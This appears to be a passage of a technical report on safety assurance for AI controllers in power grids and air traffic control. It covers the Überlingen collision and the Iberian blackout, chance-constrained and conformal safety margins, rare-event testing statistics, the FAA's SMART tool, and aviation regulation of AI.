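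Either plan could have worked alone. Suppose each aircraft can change its height by 600 feet in the time available. If only the Tupolev descends, as the controller intended, the vertical gap is 600 feet. If both crews follow TCAS, it is 1,200 feet. If the Tupolev's crew follows the controller and the Boeing's crew follows TCAS, both aircraft descend and there is no gap.

TCAS had coordinated its advice between the two aircraft, but it could not send that advice to the controller. The Boeing's crew reported their descent by radio only 13 seconds before the collision, and the controller did not register the report.

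The BFU found that the international and national rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. TCAS was a technically sound backup, but the rules did not make it clear enough that it took priority over the controller. International rules now require pilots to follow TCAS even when a controller's instruction contradicts it.

Other safeguards had also weakened at the same time. One controller was covering two workstations while a colleague rested, and maintenance had disabled the visual conflict alert and the main telephone lines. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried to call Zurich, but could not get through.

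### The Iberian blackout, 2025

The Iberian blackout described at the start of this report did not involve AI either. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* attributes it to many interacting factors, including power oscillations, gaps in voltage control and generator disconnections. The panel that investigated it had 49 members and was led by people from grid operators that the blackout had not affected, so its account is more reliable than that of any company involved.

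One of the factors was the reactive power of the lines. A line's capacitance supplies reactive power, while its inductance absorbs an amount that grows with the square of the current. If the capacitance supplies 60 units and the inductance absorbs 100 at full current, the line absorbs a net 40 units. At half the current, the inductance absorbs only 25, so the line supplies a net 35 units and pushes the voltage up. Actions that reduce the flow on lines can therefore raise the voltage.

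In the half hour before the blackout, operators had to stop two episodes in which power swung back and forth across the grid. According to *Iberian blackout* (Bialek, 2026), they reconnected ten 400-kilovolt lines, reduced exports to France and switched off some shunt reactors. These steps stopped the oscillations but also raised the voltage and left fewer reactors in service to lower it.

Power plants then began disconnecting to avoid damage. Bialek notes that the voltage on the transmission grid was still below Spain's 435-kilovolt limit during the first overvoltage trips. ENTSO-E found that many plants' protection settings did not meet the requirements or did not suit the grid. Some plants' thresholds were too low, and some disconnected instantly instead of waiting for a brief spike to pass, according to POWER Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

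A simplified example shows how such settings can cause a cascade. Suppose ten plants each hold the voltage down by 2 kilovolts, and their relays trip at 430, 431 and so on up to 439 kilovolts. When the voltage reaches 430, the first plant disconnects and the voltage rises to 432. That trips two more plants, and the voltage rises to 436. Four more then trip, which raises it to 444, and the last three disconnect. If every relay had been set to 440, none of the plants would have tripped at 430.

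Automatic load shedding came next. POWER Magazine reports that it worked as designed. Red Eléctrica (2025), Spain's grid operator, concluded the same for the transmission grid but said it lacked data on local grids. But load shedding responds to low frequency, and the underlying problem was high voltage. Bialek explains that the disconnected customers had been absorbing reactive power and drawing current through the lines, so removing them raised the voltage further. More generators tripped, and the frequency kept falling.

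Load shedding can also disconnect solar generation along with customers. If a district uses 10 MW and generates 14 MW of solar power, the grid loses a net 4 MW when the district is disconnected. The panel recommended that load-shedding schemes take this into account, for example by not disconnecting districts that are exporting power. It also recommended automatic switching of shunt reactors and defences against fast voltage changes.

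The early trips are the most worrying part for AI control. A controller told to stay below 435 kilovolts would have detected no violation on the transmission grid when the first plants disconnected. Its model would have needed the actual relay settings to predict the cascade, and even the investigators could not explain every trip.

### Data centres that disconnect together

A similar risk has emerged on the demand side. Data centres switch to their own backup power when a grid disturbance might harm their equipment. On 22 July 2026, nearly 4,000 MW of data centre demand in northern Virginia switched unexpectedly, according to PJM (2026), the region's grid operator. That is roughly the output of four large nuclear reactors. Howland (2026), in *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements*, reports that it was the largest such event in PJM's history.

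When many data centres disconnect at once, the effect is like shedding load when none needs to be shed. Generation suddenly exceeds demand, so frequency and voltage rise. PJM's operators kept the grid under control, but the event was the third measurable one of its kind in two years. An N-1 check that removes one data centre at a time would not cover such an event, because a single disturbance can disconnect many of them. A policy trained in a simulator that kept every data centre connected would also not have learned to handle it.

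PJM has proposed that large computing sites "ride through" ordinary disturbances, meaning that they stay connected while voltage and frequency briefly leave their normal ranges. National rules are moving in the same direction. In July, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* (Patel, 2026) reported that FERC, the US energy regulator, had ordered mandatory standards for data centres from NERC, which writes North America's grid reliability rules. The standards passed their final ballot in October (Patel, 2026, *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot*). NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

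### Shared faults, priority and the return of control

A backup is most valuable when it does not fail for the same reasons as the AI. Suppose an AI makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours, and the backup fails once in every 10,000 times it is needed. If the failures are independent, both happen together once in 10 million hours. But if 1% of the AI's errors come from a faulty sensor that also makes the backup fail, both fail together about once in 100,000 hours, a hundred times as often. Hobbs and colleagues cite a threshold of one in a billion flight hours for failures that commercial aviation treats as extremely improbable.

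A backup with separate software is not fully independent if it relies on the same inputs as the main system. Air traffic controllers and TCAS both depend on an aircraft's transponder to report its altitude, so one fault can give both the wrong altitude. On a grid, an AI and its monitor may use the same estimate of voltages and flows, or the same incorrect map of which switches are closed. A monitor with its own measurements and a separately built model would catch more of these errors.

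A system with several backups also needs a rule for which one prevails. Nagarajan and colleagues say that the draft standard requires a clear priority among monitors that recommend different actions, but they list the choice of priority as a subject for further research. In aviation, TCAS now comes first. An AI that issues instructions to pilots would have to follow that rule too, so it would need a reliable way to detect that TCAS has given advice.

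On grids, ride-through requirements work as a priority rule. The network takes priority within a stated range of voltage and time, so the device must stay connected. Outside that range, the device may protect itself.

The backup must eventually return control to the AI, which can also go wrong. If a backup takes over when a line's predicted loading exceeds 1 and hands control back at 0.99, a faulty AI could push the loading up again at the next step, and control would keep switching between the two. Waiting until the loading has stayed at or below a lower level, for example 0.9 for half an hour, reduces the problem. Hobbs and colleagues describe "latched" systems, which leave the backup in charge until a stated release condition is met. After an unexplained error, that condition could be an operator's approval.

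Air traffic control already uses a version of this rule. Once a pilot reports TCAS advice, the controller does not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over. The problem is harder for grids because thousands of devices may reconnect at once. POWER Magazine reports that reconnecting areas with a lot of solar power too early can bring down a newly restored part of the grid, so the Iberian panel asked for rules on when solar plants may return.

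## Safety margins and evidence under uncertainty

Shields, monitors and backups all compare a prediction with a limit, and every prediction is slightly wrong. A safety margin keeps the planned value far enough inside the limit to absorb the error. The required margin depends on how often operators will accept a violation and how well they know the prediction errors.

### How large a margin needs to be

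Suppose a line can carry 100 MW and an AI plans its flow from a wind forecast. The forecast error changes the flow by e, which follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 MW. A chance constraint requires the limit to hold with at least a stated probability:

P(f + e ≤ 100) ≥ 1 − ε

where f is the planned flow and ε is the accepted chance of an overload. A normal error lands more than 3.09 standard deviations above its mean once in 1,000 times. For 99.9% confidence, the margin is therefore 3.09 × 2 = 6.2 MW, and the AI may plan a flow of at most 93.8 MW.

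That margin covers one line. With 1,000 lines, each at its reduced limit, about one would still be overloaded at any time, as in the earlier example of a 0.999 guarantee. To have a 99.9% probability that all the lines are within limits at once, the operator can divide the accepted risk equally, which allows each line a one-in-a-million chance of overload. This requires a margin of 4.75 standard deviations, or 9.5 MW per line, and it works however the errors on different lines are related.

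Measurements and models also add errors. Suppose each adds another independent error with a standard deviation of 2 MW. The combined standard deviation is then 2 × √3 ≈ 3.5 MW, and the margin is 10.7 MW. If three teams each added a 6.2 MW margin, they would hold back 18.5 MW, much of it unnecessarily. But model errors are often systematic. If the DC approximation always understates the flow on a line by 3 MW, the operator has to add the full 3 MW to the margin.

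The normal distribution can also underestimate how often large errors occur. If the error instead follows a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a common heavy-tailed alternative, and has the same standard deviation, it exceeds 6.2 MW about six times as often.

### Covering a whole range of errors

An operator who does not trust any probability distribution for the errors can instead state a range of errors and require the limit to hold for every error in that range. This gives a robust margin.

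Suppose the forecast error at each of 16 wind farms can change the flow on a line by up to 2 MW either way. The robust margin is 32 MW, because all 16 errors might push in the same direction. If the errors were independent and evenly spread over their ranges, about 14 MW would be enough for 99.9% confidence. But one weather front can change the output of every farm together, and if all 16 errors were always equal, the 99.9% margin would be almost 32 MW.

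A robust margin gives no guarantee against errors outside its stated range, so the choice of range matters a great deal. *Enhancing Electricity-System Resilience with Adaptive Robust Optimization and Conformal Uncertainty Characterization* (2025) derives a range for power outages from past data. It sets a bound for each region and another for the total. The bound on the total excludes the case where every region has its worst outage at once.

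### Margins from past errors

Conformal prediction, the method behind those bounds, turns a record of past errors into a margin without assuming any particular distribution. The common "split" version works as follows:

1. Divide the past cases into a training set and a calibration set.
2. Fit the forecasting model on the training set only.
3. For each of the N calibration cases, calculate a score, such as how far the actual flow exceeded the forecast.
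4. Sort the scores from smallest to largest.
5. Use the score in position k as the margin, where k is (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.

With 99 calibration cases and a 95% target, the margin is the 95th smallest score. The method assumes that the calibration scores and the next score are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The next score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it falls within the margin at least 95% of the time. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) uses the same argument to decide when to issue a safety alert, given an acceptable rate of missed dangers.

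The argument needs a lot of data for rare events. A 99.9% margin requires at least 999 calibration cases, and a one-in-a-million margin requires at least 999,999. With fewer cases, k is larger than N and the method gives no finite margin. At one reading every five minutes, a million readings take nine and a half years to collect, and the grid will have changed by then.

Coverage is also only an average over situations, as *Calibrated uncertainty quantification for prosumer flexibility aggregation in ancillary service markets* (2026) points out. If four days in five are calm, a margin that covers 99% of errors on calm days and 79% on stormy ones still covers 95% overall. Most of the misses would fall on the stormy days, when the grid is least able to absorb them.

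Exchangeability fails when conditions change, for example after a new solar park opens. An AI that switches lines can also invalidate a margin, because switching changes how each forecast error spreads over the grid. The operator can then recalculate the line flows from the recorded forecast errors and calibrate again. *Safety-Critical Control under Uncertainty via Adaptive Conformal Quantile Prediction Intervals* (2026) describes a version of the method that re-estimates the margin during operation. Such a method needs errors from the new conditions before it can adjust, so it may react only after a limit has been crossed.

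### Coverage on a 73-node grid

In *Conformal Margins for Electrical Transmission Capacity Under Fixed Balancing Policies*, Balaraman, Srinivasan and Sundar (2026) tested conformal margins on a grid with 73 nodes and 120 lines, using the DC approximation. When a forecast is wrong, automatic control shares the imbalance among the generators in fixed proportions. The resulting changes in line flow do not depend on the planned dispatch, so the same margins stay valid when the planner moves generation, as long as no generator reaches its limit.

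They calibrated some margins for each line separately and others for all lines jointly, then checked them on 132 later cases:

| Target | Joint margins: all lines covered | Separate margins: average line covered | Separate margins: all lines covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 87.12% | 85.71% | 5.30% |
| 95% | 95.45% | 89.91% | 6.82% |

With separate margins, at least one of the 120 lines fell outside its margin in about 19 cases out of 20. Coverage also fell short of the target in several columns. That shortfall could be chance, because the test cases are 12 readings from each of 11 hours in July, and readings from the same hour tend to be alike. But the calibration data came from earlier days, and a change in the weather between the two periods would have broken exchangeability.

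Balaraman and colleagues then made the smallest change to each dispatch that respected the margins. They used the separate 90% margins, because the joint ones were so wide that they might leave no feasible dispatch. The original dispatches overloaded lines by up to about 15%. After the change, every line stayed within its limit in 131 of the 132 cases, and the one overload was below 0.3%.

This result is far better than the theorem's guarantee that any given line stays within its limit, with enough generation in reserve, at least 85% of the time. A flow can exceed its margin harmlessly if the line has spare capacity, and most lines do. A more congested grid might therefore have done worse with the same margins.

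### What margins cost

The safer dispatches cost 1.46% more on average and 7.79% more at worst. That seems a reasonable price for removing almost every overload, although even 1% of the fuel bill for a fleet of power stations is a lot of money.

Better calibration can reduce the capacity held back as a safety margin. *Decision-calibrated prediction sets for robust power system operations* (2026) compared two kinds of error range on a five-node grid, with a target of covering 90% of outcomes. Ordinary conformal ranges covered 95.67%, and ranges calibrated for the decision at hand covered 92.89%. Both met the target, but the ordinary ranges exceeded it by more, which usually means holding back more capacity than necessary.

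In air traffic, wider safety margins reduce capacity and can cause delays. Aircraft flying in a line at 450 knots, spaced 5 nautical miles apart, pass a given point 90 times an hour. If the spacing increases to 6 nautical miles, the rate falls to 75. If 90 aircraft still arrive every hour, 15 of them must wait or take another route.

*Plan-and-Avoid* (Tekaslan, Atkins and Neogi, 2026) adds a margin for position errors to the required separation. Suppose each aircraft's displayed position has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong by more than 0.1 nautical miles. If two aircraft are displayed more than 5.2 nautical miles apart, there is at least a 99.8% chance that the true distance is above 5 nautical miles, whatever the distribution of the errors and even if they are related. Someone still has to establish the 0.1% figure from data.

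One system plans a path for an aircraft that has lost engine power and tells nearby aircraft to move out of the way. In more than 900 simulated forced landings among recorded traffic around Washington, D.C., it found workable instructions for all 575 conflicts. It took at most 5.7 seconds, including an assumed one-second radio link delay. However, 6.5% of the instructions missed a 35-second timing threshold in an aviation standard.

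A larger margin does not always make a learned policy safer. In the small-drone tests described earlier, a pessimistic traffic picture led to more close approaches when positions were accurate.

### Learned policies with faulty data

Stress tests show how quickly a policy gets worse when its inputs are wrong. Rahman, Vlaskin and colleagues (2024) simulated how satellite-positioning errors affect conventional methods for keeping drones apart. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Drone Conflict Resolution Under Uncertainty*, Vlaskin, Rahman and colleagues (2025) then trained two policies, one with normally distributed position errors and one with exact positions.

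Training with errors made little difference to the number of losses of separation. The learned policies lost separation less often than Modified Voltage Potential, a conventional method that steers aircraft apart as if they repelled each other. The policies mostly changed speed and stayed on course.

In *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation*, Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues (2026) found that training with the most harmful errors helped more than training with random ones. They used the policy's estimate of future reward to calculate which errors would reduce its performance most, with position errors of up to 60 metres along each axis, and replaced a share of the observations with these corrupted versions.

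The ordinary policy had almost no near-collisions (drones within 100 metres of each other) until about 25% of observations were corrupted, and the specially trained policy had almost none until about 35%. With 95% corrupted, the ordinary policy had about 18 near-collisions per episode and the specially trained policy had about 5.

Zongo and colleagues drew the errors independently at every step and expect a smaller advantage when errors persist in one direction. They did not compare their method with training on random errors, so the improvement may not come from choosing the worst errors. Their proof limits how much average reward the policy can lose, but sets no limit on near-collisions.

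In *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025) corrupted the measurements given to a learned policy on a simulated 14-node grid, but not the simulation itself. At each step, their program had a set probability of picking one measurement of generation, demand or line flow and either replacing it with zero or multiplying it by a random factor. Faults lasted half an hour on average.

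When a new fault appeared in 20% of steps, the policy kept the grid running for about 95% as long as with clean data. Survival and total reward fell below 90% only when a new fault appeared at every step. But the policy earned much less reward per action, because faulty data led it to act more often. Deliberate attacks on measurements can do far more damage than random faults, and the most effective attack in these tests cut survival to below 30%.

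These results are encouraging for random faults, but measuring survival can miss overloads, as it did in the Grid2Op contests. The study belongs to AI4REALNET, an EU-funded project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic. According to CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the project has defined 62 performance measures and 12 test scenarios. Tjhay and colleagues do not specify what score a system should need to be certified for use.

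### How many hours without a violation

A clean test record is weak evidence about rare failures. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, so after n clean trials the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

In the tests by Li and colleagues described earlier, Diffusion-AC had no near-collisions in 1,000 episodes with 24 other aircraft. Its true rate could still be 0.3%, or one in about 330 episodes. Likewise, Tekaslan and colleagues' system had no failures in 575 conflicts, but its true failure rate could still be about 0.5%.

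*Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) uses conformal prediction to turn k failures in N runs into a bound of (k + 1)/(N + 1) on the failure rate. For 1,000 runs without a failure, the bound is 0.1%, but this is an average over all the test sets that the developer might have drawn. For 95% confidence in the result from one particular test set, the bound is 0.3%, the same as the rule of three gives.

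To show that an air traffic system fails less than once in ten million hours, a developer needs about 30 million hours of operation without a failure. One sector of airspace running day and night would take 3,400 years to accumulate them, and a thousand sectors would take about three and a half years. A single failure would raise the requirement to 47 million hours. Retraining the network would strictly mean starting the count again, because the new version might fail in new ways.

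The trials must also be independent and resemble real operation. Twelve five-minute steps from one quiet afternoon are not twelve independent tests. Reusing data causes a similar problem. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* proves its bound for a set of safe states chosen in advance. If the developer uses the same data to find that set and to check it, the proof no longer applies without a further argument.

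### Simulating rare failures

Importance sampling makes failures common in simulation and then corrects the probability estimate for that change. In the 2 MW example, an error above 10 MW has a probability of about 3 in 10 million. Estimating that probability to within about 10% by ordinary simulation takes roughly 350 million samples.

A developer can instead draw errors from a normal distribution centred on 10 MW, so that half of them exceed the threshold. The developer then weights each sample by its probability under the true distribution divided by its probability under the shifted one. An error of exactly 10 MW has a weight of about 0.000004. With this method, about 570 samples give the same accuracy.

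In another method, called splitting, the simulator saves the runs that come closest to a limit at each stage and restarts many copies from those points. If one run in ten passes at each of seven stages, the estimated failure probability is 0.1⁷, or one in ten million, although no stage needed many runs.

Both methods can miss a failure that develops in an unexpected way. A sampler that concentrates on high line flows may never produce the chain of overvoltage trips behind the Iberian blackout, and would then underestimate the risk. The estimates also apply only to the simulated grid, so they exclude faults that the simulator leaves out.

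### What a completion certificate proves

In October 2026, Chertkov (2026), in *How suboptimal is my stochastic network controller allowed to be?*, introduced completion certificates for grid controllers. A certificate limits how much any other controller could improve on the installed one. The cost J combines control effort with deviations from the desired state. Simulating the installed controller gives its cost, J_u, but nobody can calculate the lowest possible cost, J*, for a large grid. The method therefore calculates a lower bound on J*:

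1. Describe the random disturbances by a matrix Q, and where and how cheaply the controller can act by a matrix G.
2. Add imaginary controls until the control matrix equals Q/λ, where λ is a positive number small enough that no real control has to be removed. This requires random disturbances everywhere the real controller can act.
3. Calculate the lowest cost of this easier problem, which has the formula J⁺ = −λ log E[exp(−S/λ)]. Here S is the deviation cost of a run without any control, and E is the average over such runs.

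Any real controller can also be used in the easier problem, at the same cost, with the imaginary controls switched off, so J⁺ cannot be higher than J*. The installed controller's excess cost, J_u − J*, is therefore at most J_u − J⁺.

Chertkov tested simple controllers on a 118-node grid after a sudden loss of 657 MW of demand. With equal disturbances at every node, the certified gap was 2.8% of the controller's cost, so no redesign could reduce the cost by more than that. With uneven disturbances, the gap was 39%. It fell to 1.2% when Chertkov penalized control effort less at nodes with larger disturbances. The smaller gap does not mean that the controller improved, because the new penalties changed the definition of cost and the controller's own cost hardly changed.

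The inequality is a theorem, but the percentages are estimates from importance sampling. In the hardest case, the estimated lower bound was 0.025, but Chertkov could guarantee a bound of only about 0.0006 with 95% confidence, which is too low to be useful.

The certificate also doesn't cover hard limits. A controller can be within 3% of the optimum for its control objective and still cross a stability limit. In 192 simulated three-second runs with equal disturbances, the same type of controller let the angle across at least one line reach the 90-degree stability limit in 29% of runs. Chertkov had deliberately put the grid under heavy stress, and reports these crossings as observed frequencies without a certified bound.

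## What operators and regulators allow AI to do

At the end of 2026, AI in air traffic control and on power grids mostly gives advice, and people decide whether to follow it. Grids also have automatic controllers that act without human approval, but these mostly use fixed rules or optimisation, not learned policies. The operator is responsible for staying within the safety limits, whatever tool it uses. This arrangement protects the public only if people have the time and information to catch a bad recommendation.

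### SMART plans traffic before take-off

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation and runs its air traffic control, began using an AI tool called SMART around Washington, D.C., on 21 September 2026. According to the FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, the tool predicts traffic flows from airline schedules, weather, airport capacity and airspace conditions, then recommends routes and departure times. It looks hours or days ahead for what the FAA calls "conflicts", which are mostly cases of too many flights for the same airspace or runway.

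FAA specialists in Washington study the AI's output and forward recommendations to the national command centre in Warrenton, Virginia (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*). The command centre sends them to individual facilities, where local managers decide whether to use them. Controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

A bad recommendation therefore can't directly cause a loss of separation, but it could make one more likely. Suppose a sector's controllers can safely handle 15 aircraft at once, and SMART predicts that a reroute will bring the total to 14. If the total reaches 19 instead, the controllers must keep four more aircraft apart than they can safely handle.

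Ortutay and Funk (2026) report in *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system* that the FAA currently closes large rectangular blocks of airspace around bad weather, and that SMART should help planners use the gaps between storms. The rectangles waste airspace, but they also leave a safety margin for forecast errors. If planners route flights through a narrow gap and a storm closes it, several crews may ask to turn at once.

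The FAA awarded the contract in June to Air Space Intelligence, a startup. It is worth $875 million over 12 years and also covers a new data system for the command centre, according to the FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026) and Ryan. Alaska Airlines adopted a similar product from the company in 2021. Rose's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026) reports that the airline credits the product with saving about a million gallons of fuel a year. The airline's dispatchers still choose each route themselves.

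The FAA's early results also concern efficiency. According to Ryan, the agency had credited SMART with 180 reroutes by 10 November, fewer than four a day, which saved an average of 10 minutes and just under 80 gallons of fuel per flight. Even if none of these reroutes had caused a problem, the true problem rate could still be as high as about one in 60, by the rule of three. The published figures also omit how often SMART's traffic forecasts were wrong, which matters more for safety.

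### Lawmakers ask for the safety evidence

In a letter dated 9 October, more than two dozen members of Congress asked the FAA to pause SMART (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026). They had seen no safety evaluation or test reports, and had heard that some frontline staff learned of the launch only days before it or not at all. They asked which AI models SMART uses, how it performs in severe weather or with degraded data, and whether controllers can override a recommendation that their managers have accepted.

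Four days later, 23 House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to review the tool. *Democratic lawmakers take aim at FAA's new AI-driven air traffic tool* (Johnsson, 2026) reports that the lawmakers feared it might "hallucinate safety-critical information". Hallucination is mainly a problem with language models, so how far this fear applies depends on which models SMART contains. But conventional forecasting models can also be badly wrong, so the request for test results makes sense either way.

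The FAA's main reply is that SMART does not control aircraft and that FAA staff must review every recommendation. Phillip Buckendorf, the head of Air Space Intelligence, similarly says the human operator makes the decisions. Don Beyer, one of the lawmakers who had expressed doubts, said a conversation with the FAA's administrator had eased some of them (Graham, 2026, *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*). He still joined the later call for a pause.

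On 10 November, the FAA extended SMART to all 22 of its en route control centres. The lawmakers had understood that a 90-day evaluation would come first, but only 50 days had passed since the launch. Ryan notes that the announcement did not address their questions about testing and training.

Three days after the expansion, a telecommunications failure stopped flights across the country. The FAA ruled out SMART as a cause because the tool does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system. Ryan (2026), in *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout*, reports that 24 House Democrats wrote again on 24 November, asking for proof of validation and for the plan to keep traffic moving if SMART fails. They also raised reports of possible retaliation against employees who had questioned the pace of the rollout.

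The FAA's replies are a good answer to the fear that AI is directing aircraft, but they don't show that SMART has been validated. Mike O'Donnell, a former senior FAA official, told Ortutay and Funk that the agency needs a way to check that SMART is not giving controllers wrong information. Human review can't fully replace validation, since a manager who sees a forecast of 14 aircraft may have no independent way to know that 19 will arrive.

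### Testing AI controllers in a copy of London's airspace

Agent Mallard comes from Project Bluebird, a British research programme working on the harder task of giving instructions to aircraft. The project eventually aims to test AI control of a section of airspace in live trials, alongside human controllers.

Its agents train and are tested in a digital twin, a simulation of airspace managed from the London Area Control Centre. The team builds the twin from historical and live traffic data and a model of aircraft performance that combines physics with machine learning. The model is probabilistic, so the same climb instruction can produce a fast climb in one run and a slow one in another, and an agent can't pass its tests by relying on a single predicted path.

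The twin can run up to 200 times faster than real time, so a thousand copies could simulate the 30 million hours of operation from the earlier example in about six days. The results would be excellent evidence about the simulated airspace, but every copy would share the same errors. For example, if the model omits pilots mishearing instructions, none of the copies will simulate it.

The project also has qualified instructors assess agents as they would trainee controllers, watching them work through simulator exercises from a regulated training course and marking them on the same skills. This catches faults that a distance measurement would miss, such as the six failures to ensure separation mentioned earlier, because two aircraft can stay apart by chance even when the controller has not ensured that they will.

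However, these exams were designed for people. An examiner can assume that a trainee who handles ten varied exercises well will handle an eleventh sensibly, because people tend to fail in familiar ways. A neural network may pass all ten and then fail because of a small change that no trainee would notice. Passing the exam is therefore a sensible minimum for an AI controller, which also needs to pass the statistical tests.

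### Advice and automation on power grids

The partners in the EU-funded project AI4REALNET include the grid operators RTE in France and TenneT in the Netherlands and Germany, along with railway companies and Portugal's air traffic control provider. The project studies three ways for people and AI to share work: the AI advises and a person decides, the two learn from each other, or the AI acts while a person supervises.

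The project's 12 test scenarios and 62 performance indicators cover both technical performance and human factors, such as workload and trust, so testers can spot a tool that reduces overloads in simulation but confuses its users. The tests run mainly in simulators, so good scores would be a stronger reason for a control-room trial than for automatic operation.

TenneT has developed a tool, GridOptions, that suggests ways to switch substations to relieve congestion expected the next day. It offers operators several options because the best one may depend on facts missing from the model, such as a maintenance crew working at a substation. Planning a day ahead also leaves time for a full N-1 check.

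RTE goes further with local automatic controllers that it calls NAZA. Each monitors a small area of the grid and relieves overloads by actions such as reducing the output of wind farms. They act within seconds, without a person approving each action. But the controllers solve an optimisation problem based on a model of their area, so engineers can inspect the rules they follow. They can also take only a short list of actions, all within their own area.

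A reinforcement learning system in China has come close to this role. In 2020, Diao and colleagues described software in the control centre of the Jiangsu provincial grid that used a learned policy to regulate voltages and reduce line losses. It exchanged data with the control centre's main system every five minutes and produced answers in under a second. Their evidence came from tests on snapshots of the real grid. This is stronger evidence than tests on an artificial grid, but weaker than a record of automatic operation, because a snapshot can't react to the policy's actions.

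### Enough time to say no

Human approval works best when decisions are slow. The table compares the time available in cases from this report.

| Decision | Time available | Can a person approve each action? |
|---|---|---|
| SMART reroute | Hours or days | Yes |
| Switching plan for tomorrow's congestion | Hours | Yes |
| Line overload that its relay will tolerate for ten minutes | Minutes | Yes, if the options are few and clear |
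| Head-on airliners 20 nautical miles apart | 60 seconds until they lose separation | Barely |
| Overvoltage cascade in Spain | 24 seconds from the first listed trip to isolation | No |
| Falling frequency in the single-rotor example | 1.4 seconds | No |

There is a strong case for requiring human approval of the slow decisions. An operator may have information that the AI lacks, such as that a line is under repair or that a pilot is struggling with English. When there is an hour to spare, asking for approval causes little disruption. Requiring approval also keeps someone clearly accountable, and it forces the developer to make the AI's proposals understandable to people, which makes it easier to find out afterwards what went wrong.

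The number of decisions matters as much as their speed. Suppose an AI makes a proposal every five minutes for each of three regions, and an operator needs two minutes to check one properly. Each hour's 36 proposals would take 72 minutes to check, so the operator must either approve some without checking or let them go out of date. The problem is worst during an emergency, when the AI makes the most proposals and the operator has other work to do.

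### Why people approve bad advice

People also accept wrong advice when they have time to check it. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students do a simplified flying task. Some had a computer aid that was usually right, along with instruments they knew to be fully accurate. When the aid gave a wrong instruction that the instruments contradicted, participants followed it about 65% of the time. When the aid did not report an event, participants using the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those working without one.

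Automation can mislead experienced professionals too, though perhaps less easily than students doing an unfamiliar task. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) tested experienced air traffic controllers with a tool that predicted conflicts. When the tool worked, the controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload. When it missed a conflict, they were worse at detecting it than when working without the tool.

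An approval step can block good actions as well as let bad ones through. Westin, Borst and Hilburn recorded how air traffic controllers solved conflicts, then showed them their own solutions as if a computer had suggested them. The controllers still rejected some. On a grid that is about to overload, blocking the right action is unsafe.

Human reviewers can get worse at catching an AI's errors as the AI becomes more reliable. In an experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), people looked for target objects in cluttered images, much as baggage screeners do. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Suppose an AI makes one bad proposal in 100 and its reviewers miss 10% of the bad ones. One bad proposal then gets through for every 1,000 the AI makes. If developers reduce bad proposals to one in 10,000, but reviewers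 now miss 70% of them, one gets through for about every 14,000 proposals. Making the AI 100 times more reliable has then made the combined system only about 14 times more reliable.

That is still a large improvement, but it means a safety case can't simply multiply the AI's error rate by a reviewer's error rate from some other task. The two errors may also share a cause. For example, if the operator's screen shows the same faulty voltage measurement that misled the AI, the AI's proposal will look right.

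Some measures help operators review the AI's proposals. A control room can insert known bad proposals during training to keep reviewers alert and measure how many they catch. It can show the predicted worst line loading and the assumptions behind it instead of a recommendation alone. It can also ask operators to form their own view of difficult cases before they see the AI's answer, though this takes time.

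When decisions are too fast or too numerous for people to approve each one, it is better for people to approve the rules in advance. For example, engineers could let an AI change a battery's output by up to 20 MW whenever a line's loading exceeds 95% of its limit, and require a human decision for anything larger. Relays, automatic load shedding and TCAS already work this way. Runtime assurance matters most in these cases because its checks and backup have to provide the protection that people can't. Operators still watch for signs that the approved conditions no longer apply.

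### Aviation rules ask for a stated operating range

Aviation regulators have begun to write down what evidence they would accept. In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment on trustworthy AI. The proposal covers AI that assists a person or works in a team with one. EASA has left more independent systems for later. The proposal is a draft for comment and is not binding until EASA adopts it.

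EASA's approach starts with an operational design domain, a precise description of the conditions in which the AI may operate. For a conflict-resolution network, this might include the traffic density, aircraft types, wind and quality of position data. The developer must then show that the training and test data cover those conditions, that the network performs adequately in all of them, and that something detects when the system is operating outside them. A separate safety assessment covers what happens if the network is wrong.

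This suits the proofs and margins described earlier, because each holds only under stated assumptions. A developer could use formal verification to show that a network obeys a limit throughout its domain. But the agency's 2024 guidance, on which the proposal builds, covers networks fitted to data and leaves reinforcement learning to a later edition. Many of the policies in this report were trained with reinforcement learning, so their developers would have little agreed guidance to follow.

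EUROCAE and SAE International, two bodies that write aviation standards, have been developing a joint standard to supply the engineering detail for aircraft and ground equipment. It is known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the US. It sets out a process for specifying, training, testing and installing a machine-learning component, with records that connect each requirement to its evidence. The first edition covers only models that finish learning before they enter service. Such a standard can require a team to show that it met a separation requirement, but another document has to set the acceptable rate of violations.

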